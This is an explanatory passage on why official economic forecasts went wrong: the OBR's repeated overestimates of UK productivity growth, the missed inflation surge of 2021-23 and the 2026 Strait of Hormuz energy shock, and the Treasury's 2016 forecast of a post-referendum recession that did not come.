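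Economists also disagree for years about what caused a change in productivity growth, and a forecaster who cannot explain the change has little basis for expecting it to last. In *Has the Productivity Boom Finally Arrived?*, Plosser (September 1999) was still asking whether three and a half years of faster growth marked the end of the slowdown that had begun in 1973. By 2002 researchers' estimates of future productivity growth still ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 per cent a year, which covers almost everything between the old trend and the new one. CBO lists several possible reasons for the slowdown after 2005, including the deep recession, slower growth of the labour force, weaker investment and the slow spread of new technology between firms, but in 2023 it still described the reasons as "not fully understood".

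## British productivity forecasts since 2010

After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's official forecasters were slow to accept that productivity growth had fallen, much as American forecasters in the late 1990s had been slow to notice that it had risen. Output per hour had grown by about 2.1 per cent a year in the decade before the crisis, and in its first years the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expected growth to return to a similar rate. It has since cut its assumption to about half that rate.

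### The forecasts and the outturn

The table shows how fast the OBR expected output per hour to be growing by the final year of its five-year forecasts.

| Forecast published | Growth in final year, per cent | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 2.0 | More weight on the years since the crisis |
| March 2017 | 1.8 | Uncertainty after the Brexit vote |
| November 2017 | 1.2 | Productivity had stayed weak |
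| March 2025 | 1.3 | Little change |
| November 2025 | 1.0 | No rebound after the pandemic and the energy shock |
| October 2026 | 1.1 | Slightly stronger business investment |

Output per hour grew by an average of 0.6 per cent a year from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4 per cent a year from 2020 to 2024, according to the figures available in late 2025. *Trend setters* (Christensen and Thwaites, 2025), an analysis for the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, compares actual growth with successive OBR forecasts, which repeatedly showed a recovery that did not come.

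The OBR's *Forecasting potential output* (2022) gives the forecasters' own account of their errors. At first they assumed that productivity growth would return to 2.2 per cent a year, and when it didn't, they postponed the recovery they were forecasting. They thought the weakness came mainly from damage to the banks, which suggested that it was temporary. Later data pointed more towards worldwide causes, such as slower productivity growth in manufacturing. Business investment was also weaker than they had expected, especially after the 2016 Brexit referendum.

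These errors did less harm to the OBR's GDP forecasts because it also underestimated how many hours people would work. Unemployment was lower than forecast from 2012 onwards, and at various times migration, employment among older people and average hours were higher than forecast. Revisions to the GDP data also reduced the forecast errors. In November 2015 the OBR forecast average growth of 2.4 per cent over two years. The first official figures showed 2.1 per cent, which had been revised to 2.3 per cent by 2022.

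### The cuts of 2017 and 2025

In November 2017 the OBR lowered its forecast of average productivity growth over the next four years from 1.7 to 0.9 per cent, which reduced forecast output per hour in the fourth year by about 3 per cent. Christensen and Thwaites calculate that the revision took 0.6 percentage points off forecast growth in the final year, while the OBR now describes it as a cut of 0.5 points.

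The main new evidence was that the weakness had lasted. A month earlier the OBR had reported that productivity growth had averaged 0.2 per cent over the previous five years, according to Public Finance's *OBR budget revises down productivity growth forecast for UK*. The chancellor, Philip Hammond, told MPs that at each of the previous 16 budget statements the OBR had assumed growth would return to about 2 per cent. The OBR's *Overview of the November 2017 Economic and fiscal outlook* (2017) attributes the cut to a reassessment of the explanations for the weakness since the crisis. The OBR also expected uncertainty to keep holding back investment.

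The OBR's *Productivity growth long term* (2018) still assumed that productivity growth would recover fully, to 2.0 per cent a year from 2030-31. That figure was defensible given two and a half centuries of data, since productivity had grown by 2.1 per cent a year in the twentieth century, though by only 1.1 per cent in the nineteenth. In March 2020 the OBR cut the long-run rate to 1.5 per cent.

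The next large cut came in November 2025, when the OBR lowered its medium-term forecast of productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent. The whole reduction was in total factor productivity growth, which the OBR had expected to settle halfway between its averages before and after the financial crisis. Early data after the pandemic seemed to show productivity growth rising towards that rate, but newer data showed output per hour falling by 0.5 per cent a year between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Other measures showed some growth, but no more than in the 2010s.

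The OBR concluded that lasting causes probably explained more of the weakness than it had thought. Trade had stopped growing as a share of the economy, and finance, manufacturing and information technology no longer contributed as much to productivity growth as they had before 2008. An ageing population was also moving more workers into health and social care, where productivity is relatively low. The OBR still forecast that productivity growth would pick up modestly from 0.7 per cent in 2025, as the effects of past shocks faded and AI began to help a little. Its new forecast remained at the top of the range of outside forecasts.

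### How much weight to give recent years

A forecaster who knows the average growth rate before and after a possible structural break still has to decide how to combine them:

forecast = *w* × average of recent years + (1 − *w*) × average of earlier years

Christensen and Thwaites put average productivity growth at 2.2 per cent in the decade before the crisis and 0.5 per cent in the decade after it. Different weights give these forecasts:

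| Weight on recent years (*w*) | Forecast growth, per cent a year | Total growth over five years, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 6.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The OBR's March 2025 forecast was close to the second row, and its November 2025 forecast matches the third. The choice of *w* depends on whether the slow years were a long run of bad luck or a new trend, which can't be determined from the averages alone. A forecaster who is unsure may reasonably choose a figure in between, but it will probably be too high or too low. Soft Machines' *Why productivity growth is important* (2025), a blog post, fits a single break to the official data and finds growth of 2.1 per cent a year before 2005 and 0.48 per cent since. If the lower rate is permanent, a forecast of 1.25 per cent will be about 0.8 percentage points too high every year.

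The method also determines how quickly a forecast changes. The table shows what three simple rules would forecast if productivity growth slowed to 0.5 per cent a year after ten years at 2.2 per cent.

| Years of slow growth so far | Average of all years | Halfway between the two periods | Average of the last seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 1.35 | 0.5 |

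In March 2016 the OBR used an average of all years except 2008 and 2009, according to slides from the Resolution Foundation (2017). The halfway rule gives the same forecast after 15 slow years as after three. If slow growth continues, the seven-year average is exactly right by the seventh year. If growth instead returned to 2.2 per cent in the eighth year, the seven-year average would be 1.7 points too low and the average of all years would be 0.7 points too low.

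The City AM commentary *Make the OBR boring again* proposes that the OBR publish a rule based on the past five to seven years and adjust it for known changes. It quotes David Miles, of the OBR's committee, who called much of the current process "a finger-in-the-air exercise". A published rule would make accusations of bias harder to sustain, but someone would still have to choose the number of years.

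### What a lower forecast costs

Lower productivity growth reduces incomes and therefore tax revenue, by more each year. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, estimated that a cut of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth would add about £7 billion to borrowing in 2029-30. Christensen and Thwaites estimate the same cost per 0.1 points. A cut of 0.2 points a year leaves output 0.8 per cent lower after four years, which they estimate would cost £14 billion, as much as a 2p rise in the basic rate of income tax would raise. The gap would then grow by roughly £4 billion a year.

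In March 2025 the government was on course to meet its main budget target by only £9.9 billion, so cutting the productivity growth forecast by 0.2 points would have eliminated the margin. The choice of weights matters as much. At £7 billion for each tenth of a point, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example above would cost about £24 billion.

The actual cut of 0.3 points did less damage than these figures suggest. The OBR estimated that the cut alone could have reduced revenue by about £16 billion in 2029-30, but the OBR also raised its forecasts for inflation and wages. With income tax thresholds frozen, higher pay brings in more tax. Before any new policies, forecast revenue in 2029-30 was £16 billion higher than in March. Forecast borrowing still rose by £6 billion because forecast spending was £22 billion higher.

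### Was the OBR right to wait?

The best argument for patience is that the data are poor. Output per hour depends on an estimate of hours worked, which is based on the Labour Force Survey, a household survey whose sample has been small and biased since the pandemic. Official figures showed output per hour falling by 0.5 per cent in the year to mid-2025, while Christensen and Thwaites, using tax records to count workers, estimated that it had risen by 1.6 per cent. This one-year difference of 2.1 points is larger than the total reduction in the OBR's assumption since 2010. *Navigating in the fog*, by IPPR, another British think tank, warns that later revisions typically move a year's growth rate by about 0.6 points in either direction.

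Productivity had also rebounded after earlier shocks. If the OBR had lowered its estimate of trend growth after each weak year, governments might have raised taxes to fill a budget gap that the next revision closed. In the United States in the 1980s, people mistook a few good years for a new trend.

However, random errors in the data should make forecasts too low about as often as too high, and the OBR's productivity forecasts were mostly too high. Noisy data are a good reason to average over several years, but not to include years from before 2008. Christensen and Thwaites note that, outside the pandemic, five-year average productivity growth has not exceeded 1 per cent since 2008. By March 2025, most other forecasters, including the Bank of England, were already assuming lower growth than the OBR. Because the OBR waited, its correction also came in large steps. Christensen and Thwaites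 suggest that the OBR review the assumption every year and publish its conclusions before starting the detailed forecast.

The OBR's continued expectation that productivity growth would recover seems reasonable for the first few years after the crisis, but much less so by 2016. By then it had repeatedly revised its forecasts down, yet it still expected growth to reach 2.0 per cent within five years.

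### Too late or too gloomy?

In October 2025, when a cut to the official productivity forecast was widely expected, Christensen and Thwaites called it overdue, though they thought the most recent data were a little better than in March. They warned against reading much into one good year, because the same employment estimates that made recent productivity growth look stronger also made earlier growth look weaker.

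Others thought the OBR was about to lower its productivity forecast just as productivity recovered. City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway* reported modelling by the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, in which productivity had exceeded the OBR's forecasts on some measures. IPPR added that the OBR had not yet assessed many government policies that could raise productivity.

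Hunsaker and Pittaway (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook*, found from tax data that output per hour rose by 1.1 per cent a year in the two years to mid-2026, after falling by 0.7 per cent a year in the previous two. The 1.1 per cent rate is close to the OBR's reduced forecast.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) then changed how it measures hours worked. Its old method implied that full-time employees had for several years taken less annual leave than the legal minimum. The new method assumes that they take all their leave, which lowers measured hours and raises measured output per hour. Under the new method, productivity grew by 1.0 per cent a year from 2010 to 2024, instead of 0.4 per cent. The ONS adopted this method for its headline figures in November 2026 (ONS, 2026). In those figures, output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.5 per cent higher than a year earlier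 and 8.8 per cent higher than in 2019. Under the old method, the increase since 2019 was 3.4 per cent.

On the revised data, the OBR's forecasts before 2016 still look about a percentage point too high, but its November 2017 forecast, with growth rising to 1.2 per cent, now looks roughly right. The 1.0 per cent it chose in November 2025 equals the average since 2010 in the same data, so the OBR was not clearly too late or too gloomy.

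However, the revision gives the OBR little reason to raise its forecasts of tax revenue, because revenue depends on total output per worker. This grew by 0.7 per cent a year from 2010 to 2024 on the new method and 0.6 per cent on the old one. The OBR's November 2025 forecast implied growth of about 0.8 per cent a year, because it expected average hours to fall slightly.

Output per worker rose by 2.0 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the fastest growth since early 2018 apart from the pandemic. The Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator* questions whether the revival reflects any improvement in what British firms can do, because productivity rose when labour input stopped growing, while output grew more slowly than in the late 2010s. The ONS figures partly support this. Hours worked fell by 0.5 per cent over the latest year, but output rose by 2.0 per cent and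 accounted for most of the gain in output per hour.

The OBR did not change its judgement about underlying productivity in October 2026. It expects growth to slow to 0.7 per cent in 2027, largely because of high energy prices, and then to recover to 1.1 per cent by 2031. It finished the forecast before the ONS published the new method, and will decide at its next forecast whether to change its judgement in light of the revised data. It estimates that productivity growth 0.5 points below forecast could add up to £40 billion to borrowing, and that growth 0.5 points above forecast could reduce borrowing by up to £50 billion. Both effects are larger than it estimated a year earlier.

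## The inflation of 2021 to 2023 and the energy shock of 2026

Most central banks in advanced economies aim for inflation of about 2 per cent a year, and in the years before the pandemic they usually came close. Inflation climbed through 2021, peaked in 2022 and then fell quickly. Official forecasters missed the surge. For the next two years, those in Britain also expected inflation to fall further and faster than it did, much as they had kept expecting productivity growth to recover.

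### The size of the miss

In early 2021 American forecasters expected inflation to rise from 1.3 per cent in 2020 to roughly 2 per cent in 2022. According to CBO, inflation reached 4.7 per cent in 2021 and 8.0 per cent in 2022, a 40-year high. None of the 18 members of the Federal Reserve's committee expected more than 2.5 per cent in 2021, according to Financial Advisor's *Why did almost nobody see inflation coming* (2022). The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the British figures, and *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, by the IMF economists Koch and Noureldin (2023), measures the IMF's errors.

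| Forecaster and date | Inflation measured | Forecast | Outturn | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, administration and Blue Chip, early 2021 | US consumer prices, 2022 | about 2 | 8.0 | about −6 |
| Federal Reserve committee, 2021 | US prices excluding food and energy, 2021 | 2.5 at most | about 4.5 | −2 or larger |
| Bank of England, August 2021 | UK consumer prices, end of 2022 | 2.6 | 10.8 | −8.2 |
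| IMF, January 2021 | World average, 2021 | | | −1.7 |
| IMF, January 2022 | World average, 2022 | | | −3.2* |

Inflation is in per cent and errors are in percentage points. A negative error means the forecast was too low. The asterisk marks an error measured against the IMF's October 2022 estimates, because the year was not yet over.

The two-year inflation forecasts that CBO, the administration and Blue Chip made in early 2021 had the largest errors of any that each had made since 1981. By a rough calculation, CBO's 2021 forecast accounts for more than a third of the total squared error in its 41 forecasts over that period. Private forecasters were also far too confident. In May 2021 a panel of 36 gave American inflation, excluding food and energy, a one in 200 chance of exceeding 4 per cent that year.

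The European Central Bank (ECB) had a similar experience. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared the root mean square errors of six central banks' inflation forecasts one year ahead:

| Central bank | 2015 to 2019 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
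| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |

Each bank forecasts its own country's official measure of inflation, and energy prices affected some countries more than others, so small differences between the banks mean little. The Bank of England was in the middle of the group.

### How inflation built up

Supply problems put the first upward pressure on prices. Lockdowns closed factories and disrupted shipping, and the New York Fed's index of global supply-chain pressure rose to 4.3 standard deviations above its pre-pandemic average. Consumers who could not travel or eat out bought goods instead, just as goods became harder to supply.

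Demand then recovered faster than forecasters expected. Governments had supported incomes through the lockdowns, households had saved some of the money, and vaccines allowed economies to reopen in 2021. According to a Dallas Fed paper, American relief spending was substantially larger than support elsewhere.

Energy and food prices also rose sharply. Compared with the start of 2021, oil prices were about 150 per cent higher in June 2022, and British gas prices were 520 per cent higher in August 2022. Households paid more for fuel and heating, and firms paid more to make and transport almost everything else.

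Finally, wages and prices began to push each other up. Workers whose pay had fallen behind prices asked for larger rises, and employers who were short of staff agreed to them. Firms then raised prices to cover the higher wages. British earnings were still growing by 5.6 per cent in 2024-25, well after energy prices had dropped.

Economists disagree about how much each pressure contributed. The Dallas Fed attributes the surge in American inflation mainly to "cost push" factors such as supply problems. But some of the studies that Koch and Noureldin review attribute inflation more to demand in the United States and more to supply in the euro area.

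### Why forecasts kept returning to 2 per cent

Many inflation forecasts rest on some form of the Phillips curve, which links inflation to spare capacity. Koch and Noureldin use this version:

inflation = expected inflation − *k* × slack + supply shocks

Slack is the share of the economy's capacity that is idle, and *k* measures how strongly slack lowers inflation. Suppose people expect 2 per cent inflation, *k* is 0.2 and the forecaster thinks 3 per cent of capacity is idle. The inflation forecast is then 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 per cent. If the economy is actually running 3 per cent above capacity, inflation will be 2.6 per cent. Even an error of 6 per cent of GDP in estimating slack changes the forecast by only 1.2 points.

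Supply shocks are the other way this equation can produce high inflation, but forecasters seldom have a basis for predicting new ones. Beyond the next few months, they therefore forecast inflation close to the rate they assume people expect, which was about 2 per cent after decades of stability.

IMF economists reasoned this way in early 2021. *The IMF's Forecasting and Policy Advice Formulation Processes During the Pandemic*, a background paper by Loungani, Mate and colleagues (2023), recounts that the IMF expected economies to have spare capacity until after 2022 and inflation to "remain subdued". Staff added that inflation would not rise much even if there was less slack than they thought, because *k* had fallen over time.

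Both judgements were wrong. Output in the seven largest advanced economies fell by 3.5 to almost 10 per cent in 2020, but lockdowns also reduced what those economies could produce, and much of the missing output was therefore not idle capacity. The labour market was also much tighter than unemployment suggested, judging by the number of vacancies per unemployed person. Koch and Noureldin also argue that shortages temporarily made prices more sensitive to demand, which amounts to a larger *k*.

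Critics often blame a third assumption, that expectations were "anchored", meaning that people would keep expecting inflation of about 2 per cent whatever happened. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* gives this as the probable reason the Bank first treated the surge as temporary. It is a weak explanation for 2021, because Koch and Noureldin find little or no evidence that expectations had moved much that year. It fits the following years better, because the OBR concludes that British workers based their pay demands largely on recent inflation, even though inflation expectations had been low and steady when the shock arrived. A forecaster could be right that people expected low inflation in the long run and still underestimate the pay rises workers would seek to make up for lost income.

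### Second-round effects

The OBR's June 2026 evaluation divides the effect of energy prices into two parts. Direct effects are the higher cost of petrol, gas and electricity. Second-round effects are the further increases as firms and workers respond. In a simple form:

total effect on prices = direct effect × (1 + *s*)

In March 2022 the OBR assumed that *s* was 25 per cent. It later put the figure closer to 50 per cent. If higher energy costs directly raise consumer prices by 4 per cent, the total rise is 5 per cent on the first assumption and 6 per cent on the second. The difference matters because the second-round effects arrive later than the direct ones, when the forecast already shows inflation falling to target.

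The OBR's estimates of the direct effects of energy prices were about right, given the actual prices. Its largest errors on fuel and utility bills came from the market prices it had assumed. Gas in 2022-23 cost five times what markets had expected when the OBR made its March 2021 forecast.

The OBR gives three likely reasons for the larger second-round effects. Firms and workers react more strongly when inflation is already high, the labour market was tighter than it had thought, and higher interest rates took longer than expected to restrain spending because more homeowners had fixed-rate mortgages. The Bank of England partly disagrees about interest rates. Its staff found signs that higher rates had worked faster than in the past, though with a smaller peak effect. The large bank deposits households built up during the pandemic may have changed how they responded. Both accounts are uncertain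 because the evidence comes from a single episode.

Forecasters continued to underestimate British inflation after the shock was known. In March 2023 the OBR forecast inflation of 0.6 per cent in 2024-25, but the actual rate was 2.4 per cent. Its March 2024 forecast was also too low, at 1.6 per cent. In March 2023 it had also expected earnings to grow by 1.7 per cent in 2024-25, less than a third of the actual rate.

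### How much was the war in Ukraine?

Forecasters' main defence is that they could not have known Russia would invade Ukraine in February 2022. Bernanke broadly accepts this defence. Central banks with different models and staff made similar errors at the same time, which suggests that global shocks mattered more than any one bank's mistakes. Philip Shaw, an economist at the bank Investec, adds in Hargreaves Lansdown's *Bank of England forecasts in the dock as Bernanke verdict looms* that Britain depended more on European gas markets than comparable countries did. The ECB blamed most of its errors on energy and food prices.

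Bank of England staff reran the August 2021 forecast with the energy prices that actually followed. Those prices accounted for about 4 of the 8.2 percentage points by which the forecast missed inflation at the end of 2022. Higher prices for imported goods explained almost 1 more point under the Bank's usual assumptions. Staff think import prices contributed another 2 points because firms passed on their costs faster and more fully than in the Bank's models.

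Those last 2 points are a modelling error, since the Bank would have missed them even if it had known import prices in advance. Some of the 4 points for energy may be modelling error too, because staff calculated them with a model that the Bank had since improved to handle energy better, and the 2021 version might have given a different answer. The forecast also assumed that the Bank's interest rate would rise by only 0.45 points, as markets then expected. It rose by 5.15 points, which kept inflation, and therefore the forecast error, lower than it would otherwise have been.

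The timing also weakens the defence. American inflation averaged 4.7 per cent in 2021, before the invasion, and the IMF's error for the United States was larger that year than in 2022. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was also well above forecast in many countries in 2021. The defence fits the euro area better, because the IMF's core errors there were smaller than in the United States or Britain. The Bank's report says in one place that gas prices rose by over 600 per cent in the year to January 2022, and in another spreads a rise of that size over 2021 and 2022, but on either dating part of the increase came before the war.

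The strongest evidence against the defence comes from the forecasts made after the invasion. In 2023-24 gas prices fell to around half the level the OBR had assumed in March 2023, which should have pushed inflation below forecast. Instead consumer prices rose by 8.2 per cent over the two years to 2024-25, against a forecast of 4.8 per cent. The war can explain much of the peak in inflation, but forecasters' underestimate of how wages and prices would respond better explains what came next.

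### What the reviews found

Bernanke's most serious criticism was of the Bank's tools. Some software was out of date, staff had to move results between models by hand, and years of makeshift repairs had made the system too unwieldy to produce alternative scenarios easily. He recommended replacing or thoroughly revamping Compass, the main model, which Stockton had criticised in 2012 for its lack of financial detail.

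Bernanke also criticised the Bank's habit of starting each forecast from the previous one and making small adjustments. This usually works, but it can make the Bank slow to recognise that the economy has changed. Staff and committee members can also repeatedly use their judgement to correct a model's output without asking why it needs correcting. Bernanke wanted staff to report large errors regularly and to separate those caused by wrong assumptions about energy prices or interest rates from those caused by the models.

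Koch and Noureldin found that the IMF's economists also revised their inflation forecasts too slowly in response to new data, and that errors were larger in countries where revisions were slower. From early 2021 to the autumn of 2022, the IMF's quarterly forecasts of headline inflation were about 1.8 percentage points too low on average.

The same institution had revised its growth forecasts quickly in 2020. In April it expected world output to fall by about 3 per cent, in June by nearly 5 per cent, and in October by somewhat less than it had expected in June. The April figure was close to the outcome. Loungani and colleagues regard this zigzag as a good sign, because news seldom arrives smoothly. The institution may have revised faster in 2020 partly because everyone could see the lockdowns, whereas rising prices in early 2021 still had a reassuring explanation.

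By February 2021 Olivier Blanchard, the IMF's former chief economist, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, were warning that the planned American relief spending was too large and risked overheating the economy. Loungani and colleagues suspect that IMF staff were reluctant to question the major central banks' view, the same deference that evaluators had criticised after 2008.

Later evidence partly supports the warnings. Among advanced economies, Koch and Noureldin found larger errors in core inflation forecasts where governments had announced larger relief packages in 2020. Those announcements were public, so forecasters could have used them. But the result depends on Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, so forecasters would have had little basis for applying it everywhere.

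Forecasters could also overshoot. Rahbari (2024), in *Why have inflation forecasts been so wrong*, points out that by the time institutions published their reviews, they were lowering their inflation forecasts almost as fast as they had raised them. Many economists had also expected higher interest rates to cause a recession in 2023.

### The OBR's pandemic scenarios

In July 2020 the OBR did not know how long the pandemic would last, so it published three scenarios instead of a single forecast. British output would regain its previous peak by early 2021 in the upside scenario, by the end of 2022 in the central one and in the third quarter of 2024 in the downside one. In its 2026 evaluation, the OBR compares all three with what happened over the next five years.

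Output followed a path between the central and upside scenarios. Unemployment rose less, and for a shorter time, than in the central scenario, probably in part because the government extended its furlough scheme. However, more people than expected left the labour force and stayed out of it, and immigration was much higher than the OBR had assumed.

None of the scenarios allowed for high inflation, the risk that turned out to matter most for public spending and tax revenue, although their range of outcomes looked wide. The OBR used the same inflation path in all three because it thought the pandemic would weaken demand along with supply. Consumer prices rose by 23.8 per cent over the period to 2024-25, about three times the 7.7 per cent in the scenarios.

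This mistake is hard to see in the borrowing figures. In 2024-25 the government spent £216 billion more than in the central scenario and collected £180 billion more in revenue, so it borrowed £152 billion instead of £116 billion. As a share of GDP, borrowing was broadly in line with the scenario over the medium term. Inflation raised benefits, debt interest and tax receipts, and the government also increased both spending and taxes.

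Scenarios were more useful when they varied the assumption that turned out to be wrong. In March 2023 the OBR published versions of its forecast with higher and lower energy prices, and prices in 2023-24 were much closer to the lower version than to the central forecast. In August 2022 the Bank of England's central forecast assumed that gas prices would stay near their record high, but its committee also considered a scenario in which they fell as markets expected, and they ended up falling even faster than that.

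### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by shutting the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's crude oil and natural gas normally passes through the strait. The OBR had already finalised its March 2026 forecast, which it published a few days later without any allowance for the war. In March 2020 it had likewise published a forecast shortly before Britain's first lockdown.

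The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said it had planned to raise its forecast for world growth in 2026 to 3.4 per cent, but it cut the forecast instead (Daily Sabah, *IMF lowers 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1% on Mideast war risks*, 2026). The table combines the January and April figures from Commersant's *IMF downgrades global growth outlook as Iran war hits prices* (2026) with the July figures from Investment Executive's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year* (2026).

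| IMF forecast made in 2026 | World growth in 2026, per cent | World inflation in 2026, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| April | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| July | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The July forecast assumed that oil prices would be nearly 32 per cent higher in 2026 and heavy investment in AI and other technology would offset part of the damage. The OECD (2026) was more pessimistic and cut its growth forecast for the year to 2.8 per cent.

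Between January and July 2026 the IMF raised its forecast for world inflation by 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average increase of 3.2 points in its forecasts between January and October 2022. By midsummer the shock therefore looked much smaller than that of 2022, although the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) reported that the worldwide fall in inflation had stalled and that renewed fighting could make things worse. The two consecutive increases could mean that IMF economists were again revising too slowly, or that the disruption continued for longer than they had assumed. The OECD also stressed that nobody knew how long the conflict would last.

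In Britain, the outcome depends heavily on second-round effects, and there are reasons to expect smaller ones than in 2022. The labour market had weakened by more than the Bank of England forecast, and the OBR estimated that the economy was 1 per cent below capacity at the start of 2026. Workers with fewer job openings have less power to demand higher pay. But the Bank also thinks that firms and workers may have made lasting changes to how they set prices and wages, in which case they may respond quickly even in a weaker economy. Applying the 50 per cent estimate from 2022 would assume that the response does not depend on the state of the labour market, which contradicts the OBR's explanation of 2022.

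### What forecasters changed after 2022

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. It has since improved the treatment of energy in its main model, adjusted its estimate of how quickly interest rates affect the economy and built a new model of global export prices. It also has models in which large shocks have disproportionately large effects, an effect its main forecasting models cannot represent. Its Monetary Policy Committee now publishes a forecast that most members consider a reasonable baseline, instead of its best collective judgement, and gives more attention to scenarios.

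The OBR has raised its assumption for second-round effects and rewritten its equations for wages, food prices and the prices of non-traded goods and services. It is still reviewing how energy prices affect productivity. In 2022 it estimated that a 10 per cent rise in fossil fuel prices over the medium term would lower potential output by 0.13 per cent at first and 0.18 per cent eventually, but Britain's use of fossil fuels has probably changed since then.

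The IMF department that deals with monetary policy has brought in outside advisers and visiting scholars and set up a monthly group to discuss it, which may reduce the risk of groupthink. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* presented a "reference forecast" instead of the usual baseline because its economists found it hard to settle on consistent assumptions while the war was developing.

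These changes address how forecasters translate an energy shock into inflation, but they do not help forecasters predict energy prices, which the OBR and the Bank of England still generally take from financial markets.

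## Recessions that were forecast and did not come

Forecasters miss most recessions, but they also raise false alarms. In May 2016 the British Treasury forecast that a vote to leave the European Union would cause an immediate recession, but the economy kept growing after the vote. In late 2022 economists widely expected a recession in the United States, and the Bank of England projected a long one in Britain. The American economy grew strongly in 2023, and British output fell only briefly and slightly.

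### The Treasury's forecast of May 2016

A month before the EU referendum, HM Treasury (2016) published two scenarios for the two years after a vote to leave. It compared both with the OBR's March 2016 forecast, which assumed that Britain would stay. George Osborne, the chancellor, presented the milder scenario, the "shock", as the central conclusion and called the other a credible risk.

| | Growth per quarter, first year | Growth per quarter, second year | GDP after two years, compared with staying | Extra unemployment |
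|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBR forecast, staying in the EU | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | | |
| Shock | −0.1 | 0.2 | −3.6 | 520,000 |
| Severe shock | −1.0, then −0.4 | 0.0 to 0.1 | −6.0 | 820,000 |

Growth and GDP are in per cent.

Treasury economists combined three effects. They expected firms and households to cut spending at once because leaving would make them poorer in the long run. They also expected uncertainty to make people postpone spending. To estimate how much, they averaged six indicators, including share price volatility and consumer surveys, into an index and measured how the economy had responded when it rose over more than 25 years. In the shock scenario the index rose by one standard deviation, to just below its peak in the early 1990s recession, and stayed there for two years. They also assumed that lenders would charge companies an extra 1.3 percentage points in interest and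 households an extra 0.7. They fed these effects into NiGEM, a model of the world economy that NIESR maintains.

Both scenarios kept the Bank of England's interest rate fixed. The Treasury reasoned that a weaker pound would raise inflation while weaker spending would lower it, so it was unclear whether the Bank would raise or cut the rate.

The recession in the shock scenario consisted of four quarterly falls of 0.1 per cent. The economist Andrew Lilico objected in the *Spectator* that falls of 0.2 per cent in alternate quarters would have reduced output by the same amount without counting as a recession, and that statisticians cannot measure GDP to the nearest 0.1 per cent. He was right about the recession label, but the scenario also showed a large loss of output, which is a better test of the forecast.

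### What happened after the vote

British output grew by 0.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2016, according to Euronews' *Have economists' Brexit forecasts been too negative* (2017). Growth slowed from 2.2 per cent in 2015 to 1.8 per cent in 2016, and by July 2017 the consensus forecast for that year was 1.6 per cent.

Full Fact's *How accurate have Brexit forecasts been since the referendum* (2018) reports a comparison by the Institute for Fiscal Studies. Before the referendum, forecasters who assumed that Britain would stay in the EU expected the economy to grow by 6.5 per cent between 2015 and 2018. After the vote, their average forecast fell to 4.4 per cent, and actual growth was 4.9 per cent. This later forecast was nearly right about total growth but wrong about its timing, because forecasters expected a sharp slowdown in 2017 and a rebound in 2018.

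Growth therefore fell 1.6 points short of what forecasters had expected before the vote, less than half the loss in the shock scenario. That may understate the damage, since the euro area did better than expected over the same period. In January 2019, *The economic experts were right about Brexit* (Chadha, 2019) put output 2 to 3 per cent below where it would otherwise have been, so the Treasury was too pessimistic even by that estimate.

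Some other forecasters did better. NIESR's *Brexit forecasters* (2017) finds that its own forecast and the OECD's, which both showed a slowdown, were fairly accurate, while a group called Economists for Brexit wrongly expected growth to speed up. NIESR was judging its own forecast, but it also maintains the model the Treasury used, so the Treasury's error seems more likely to have come from its assumptions than from the model.

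### Why there was no recession in 2016

Policy changed after the forecast. *Short and long term forecasts*, by the pro-EU campaign group London4Europe, notes that the Bank of England offered banks £250 billion straight after the vote and cut its interest rate on 4 August 2016. The government also waited until March 2017 to start the formal process of leaving. These steps probably helped, but they are unlikely to explain much of the early growth, because the Bank still expected that month that the economy would stagnate for the rest of the year.

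The Treasury's larger mistake was about consumers. Household spending grew by 2.8 per cent in 2016, the fastest rate since 2007. By early 2017 households were saving only 1.7 per cent of their income, the lowest share since at least 1963. *Was Mark Carney wrong*, published by InFacts, another pro-EU campaign, explains that forecasters had assumed people would expect to become poorer and save more. Many people did not expect this, and McRae notes in *The Brexit apocalypse has been deferred* that more than half of voters had got the result they wanted.

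The Treasury may also have overestimated the effect of uncertainty. Its uncertainty index had peaked during the recession of the early 1990s and the 2008 crisis, when people had other reasons to spend less, so the index's past relationship with the economy probably overstated the effect of uncertainty alone.

Employers kept hiring, although the Treasury had expected job losses. Businesses did hold back investment, as the Treasury had predicted, but investment is a much smaller part of spending than consumption. In slides for *Brexit* (Barnard, Bean and Rutter, 2019), Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, blamed uncertainty for the weak investment.

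### The long-run estimate

In April 2016 the Treasury had published a separate estimate of how leaving the EU would affect GDP after 15 years. With a negotiated trade agreement, it expected GDP to be 6.2 per cent lower than if Britain stayed, within a range of 4.6 to 7.8 per cent. It reasoned that new barriers would reduce trade and foreign investment and so lower productivity. This argument does not depend on how people behave in the months after a vote, so the absence of a recession is not evidence against it.

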